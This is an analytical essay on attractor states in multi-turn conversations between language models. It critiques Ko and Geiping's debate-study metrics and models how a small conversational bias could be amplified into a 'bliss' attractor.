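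Observations from two readers suggest that GPT-4o may have two end states. In one reader's tests, about 30 conversations between copies of the model mostly ended in repeated bullet points about technology. In the other reader's example, GPT-4o talked to a chatbot that already had a mystical persona and soon wrote in the same style. That reader found such personas hard to bring out in tests but reliable once present. Two basins would explain these results, but so would imitation, because the chatbot kept sending mystical messages.

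Training also changed how the conversations ended. In tests of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, one early version ended up repeating the same two messages exactly, whatever the opening. Later versions talked about more varied subjects, and an even later one mostly ended up talking about stillness.

These tests used few conversations, and people judged the endings largely by reading them. One reader pointed out that the open-ended prompts may also have encouraged dreamy conversation.

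Another informal study found five clusters in what DeepSeek-V3 said it was "feeling" after each of 1,000 existing conversations. About a fifth of those conversations were close to pornographic, and one of the clusters was sensual. The clusters may therefore reflect what the conversations were about rather than states the model settles into.

### Twenty-turn debates

Ko and Geiping studied this more systematically by comparing self-play with debates between different models. They used 20 controversial topics, such as zoos and the four-day working week. In each debate, they instructed one speaker to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. The speakers took 20 turns after a neutral opening message.

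The researchers converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the text, and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. When each model debated itself, its debates moved from a shared starting region towards a region of its own. This also happened when the speakers had no assigned sides. When the researchers repeated selected debates with different random choices, the endpoints (the positions of the last replies) were in similar regions.

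To measure how distinct these regions were, they calculated a basin separation score:

score = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints ÷ spread of the model's own endpoints

The spread is the average squared distance from the centre of the model's endpoints. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score cannot fall below 1.

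Suppose model A's endpoints are at 0 and 2 on a line, with centre 1 and spread 1. If model B's endpoints are also at 0 and 2, the four squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Dividing by A's spread gives a score of 2, even though the models end in the same places. In general, the score is 1, plus B's spread divided by A's spread, plus the squared distance between the two centres divided by A's spread. The distance between centres contributes only about 1.09 of Gemini Flash's 4.08 and about 0.31 of Nemotron's score.

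The regions may still be separate, because groups can be easy to tell apart in 384 dimensions even when their centres are fairly close. On another measure, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping endpoints by model scored 0.066 and grouping them by topic scored −0.032. The researchers calculated these scores from a two-dimensional projection, and describe the grouping by model as weak but positive.

If a model had a single end state, its debates on different topics should become more alike as they went on. The spread between topics fell in three models and rose in five. However, six of the eight models had exactly the same spread at the first turn, probably because that turn was the shared opening message. The openings all followed a similar pattern, so some increase in spread after them would be unsurprising even if the later replies were converging.

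A model's endpoints could also cluster without any attraction. Embeddings represent writing style and subject matter as well as character, and a model can write in the same style from its first reply.

Scores for particular behaviours show more clearly what the endpoints have in common. A judge model scored how much each model commented on the conversation itself, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.116 for the next-highest model. In Anthropic's open-ended conversations, half of Haiku 4.5's exchanges also focused on the conversation itself. The same habit appeared after very different openings, which is better evidence for a stable tendency than the position of an embedding.

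### How much do partners pull each other?

Ko and Geiping then paired different models to see whether each moved towards the other's self-play endpoint. Their measure, partnerward pull, is 0 if the model doesn't move along the line between the two endpoints and 1 if it moves all the way. They measured movement away from that line separately, as a fraction of the line's length.

For example, suppose model A ends at (0, 0) in self-play and model B ends at (10, 0). In a debate with each other, A ends at (3, 8) and B at (6, 0). A's pull is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3, and its movement off the line is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. B's pull is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The gap along the line has shrunk from 10 to 3, but because A also moved sideways, the two are still about 8.5 apart, only 15% closer than in self-play.

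Across 17 pairings, the two models' endpoints were 23.6% closer on average than in self-play. The figure ranged from 68.0% for the pairing of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.665. But GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, so we can't tell whether other models would move it as easily.

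A positive pull doesn't necessarily mean that the partner attracted the model. Suppose a model's last reply has nothing particular in common with either self-play endpoint, so that the three points form an equilateral triangle. The reply then has a pull of 0.5, because it is level with the midpoint of the line between the endpoints, and its distance from the line is 0.87 of the line's length. The models' average pulls ranged from 0.27 to 0.67, and their average movement off the line ranged from 0.73 to 0.89, so unrelated variation could produce many of these numbers.

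Ko and Geiping corrected for this in the second measure by replacing each endpoint with one from the same model's self-play on a different topic. The average movement off the line was then 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real debates, so ordinary differences between topics could account for most of it. They did not report a similar correction for the pull.

The difference between two partners' pulls is more informative, because unrelated replies of the triangular kind would give both partners the same pull. Nemotron's pull towards Claude Haiku was 0.54 higher than Haiku's pull towards Nemotron. GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Grok also moved towards Haiku more than it moved towards them, but the difference with Qwen 3.5 was too small to be clear. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. This is good evidence that some models influence their partners more than others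 do.

But Haiku could strongly influence other models without having a deep basin, because its comments may be especially easy to imitate or may invite similar replies. Each model also keeps receiving messages from its partner, so these debates show how a model responds to a continuing push. To test whether a model returns to its usual end state after the push stops, researchers could let Haiku and another model talk for ten turns, then replace Haiku with a second copy of the other model. If the two copies went back to their usual end state while the earlier messages remained in the context, something would be pulling them there.

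Measuring basin size would need another test, because each topic had only one opening and every debate stopped after 20 turns. Researchers would have to vary the opening gradually to find where the ending changed, and continue some debates past 20 turns to check that they had settled.

### Amplifying a small bias

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* mentions a possible explanation for spiritual bliss, given in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). On this account, each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, and the small increases add up. Astral Codex Ten compares this with repeatedly passing a picture through an AI image generator, which usually ends in a caricature.

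A simple equation shows when this would produce an attractor:

next message's warmth = g × last message's warmth + b

A tone of 0 is neutral, b is the small amount of warmth that each copy adds, and g is how much of the other's warmth it returns. The table uses b = 0.1. The first three result columns start from a neutral message, and the last starts from a cold one.

| g | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 30 | Turn 30 after a start at −2 |
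|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.59 | 16.4 | −18.4 |

When g is below 1, the conversation approaches the same tone wherever it starts, so there is one attractor. When g is 0.9, that attractor is at 1, ten times the original bias. When g is above 1, the conversation keeps getting warmer if it starts above −1 and colder if it starts below −1. Real messages can't get warmer or colder forever, so some limit would eventually stop the change, leaving two attractors with a boundary between them at −1.

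Amplification is therefore compatible with the attractor account, since it is one way an attractor could form. It also leads to a prediction that researchers could test by varying how warm or hostile conversations are at the start. If every conversation still ended in bliss, there would probably be one attractor, but if those that started coldly enough became hostile, there would be at least two.

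The debates partly fit this explanation. Average agreement across all the conversations rose from 0.279 in the first few turns to 0.688 in the last few, on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the speakers had been told to take opposite sides. Praise became more common than criticism, and the speakers hedged less, but their opinions did not generally become more extreme. When Ko and Geiping did not assign sides, each model levelled off at its own position on the topics. Self-play therefore seems to amplify some tendencies, such as friendliness, more than others.

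The belief-updating account instead treats each mystical message as further evidence that the speaker is mystical. But an exact Bayesian's own messages don't shift its beliefs on average (the martingale property). Most of Claude Opus 4's conversations could therefore end in bliss only if the model had given that ending a high probability from the beginning, perhaps because its training data contain many stories in which AIs talk about consciousness. Researchers could check this by giving the model only the opening and asking it many times to write the thirtieth message. If few of those messages were mystical, the conversation itself must have caused most of the shift toward bliss.
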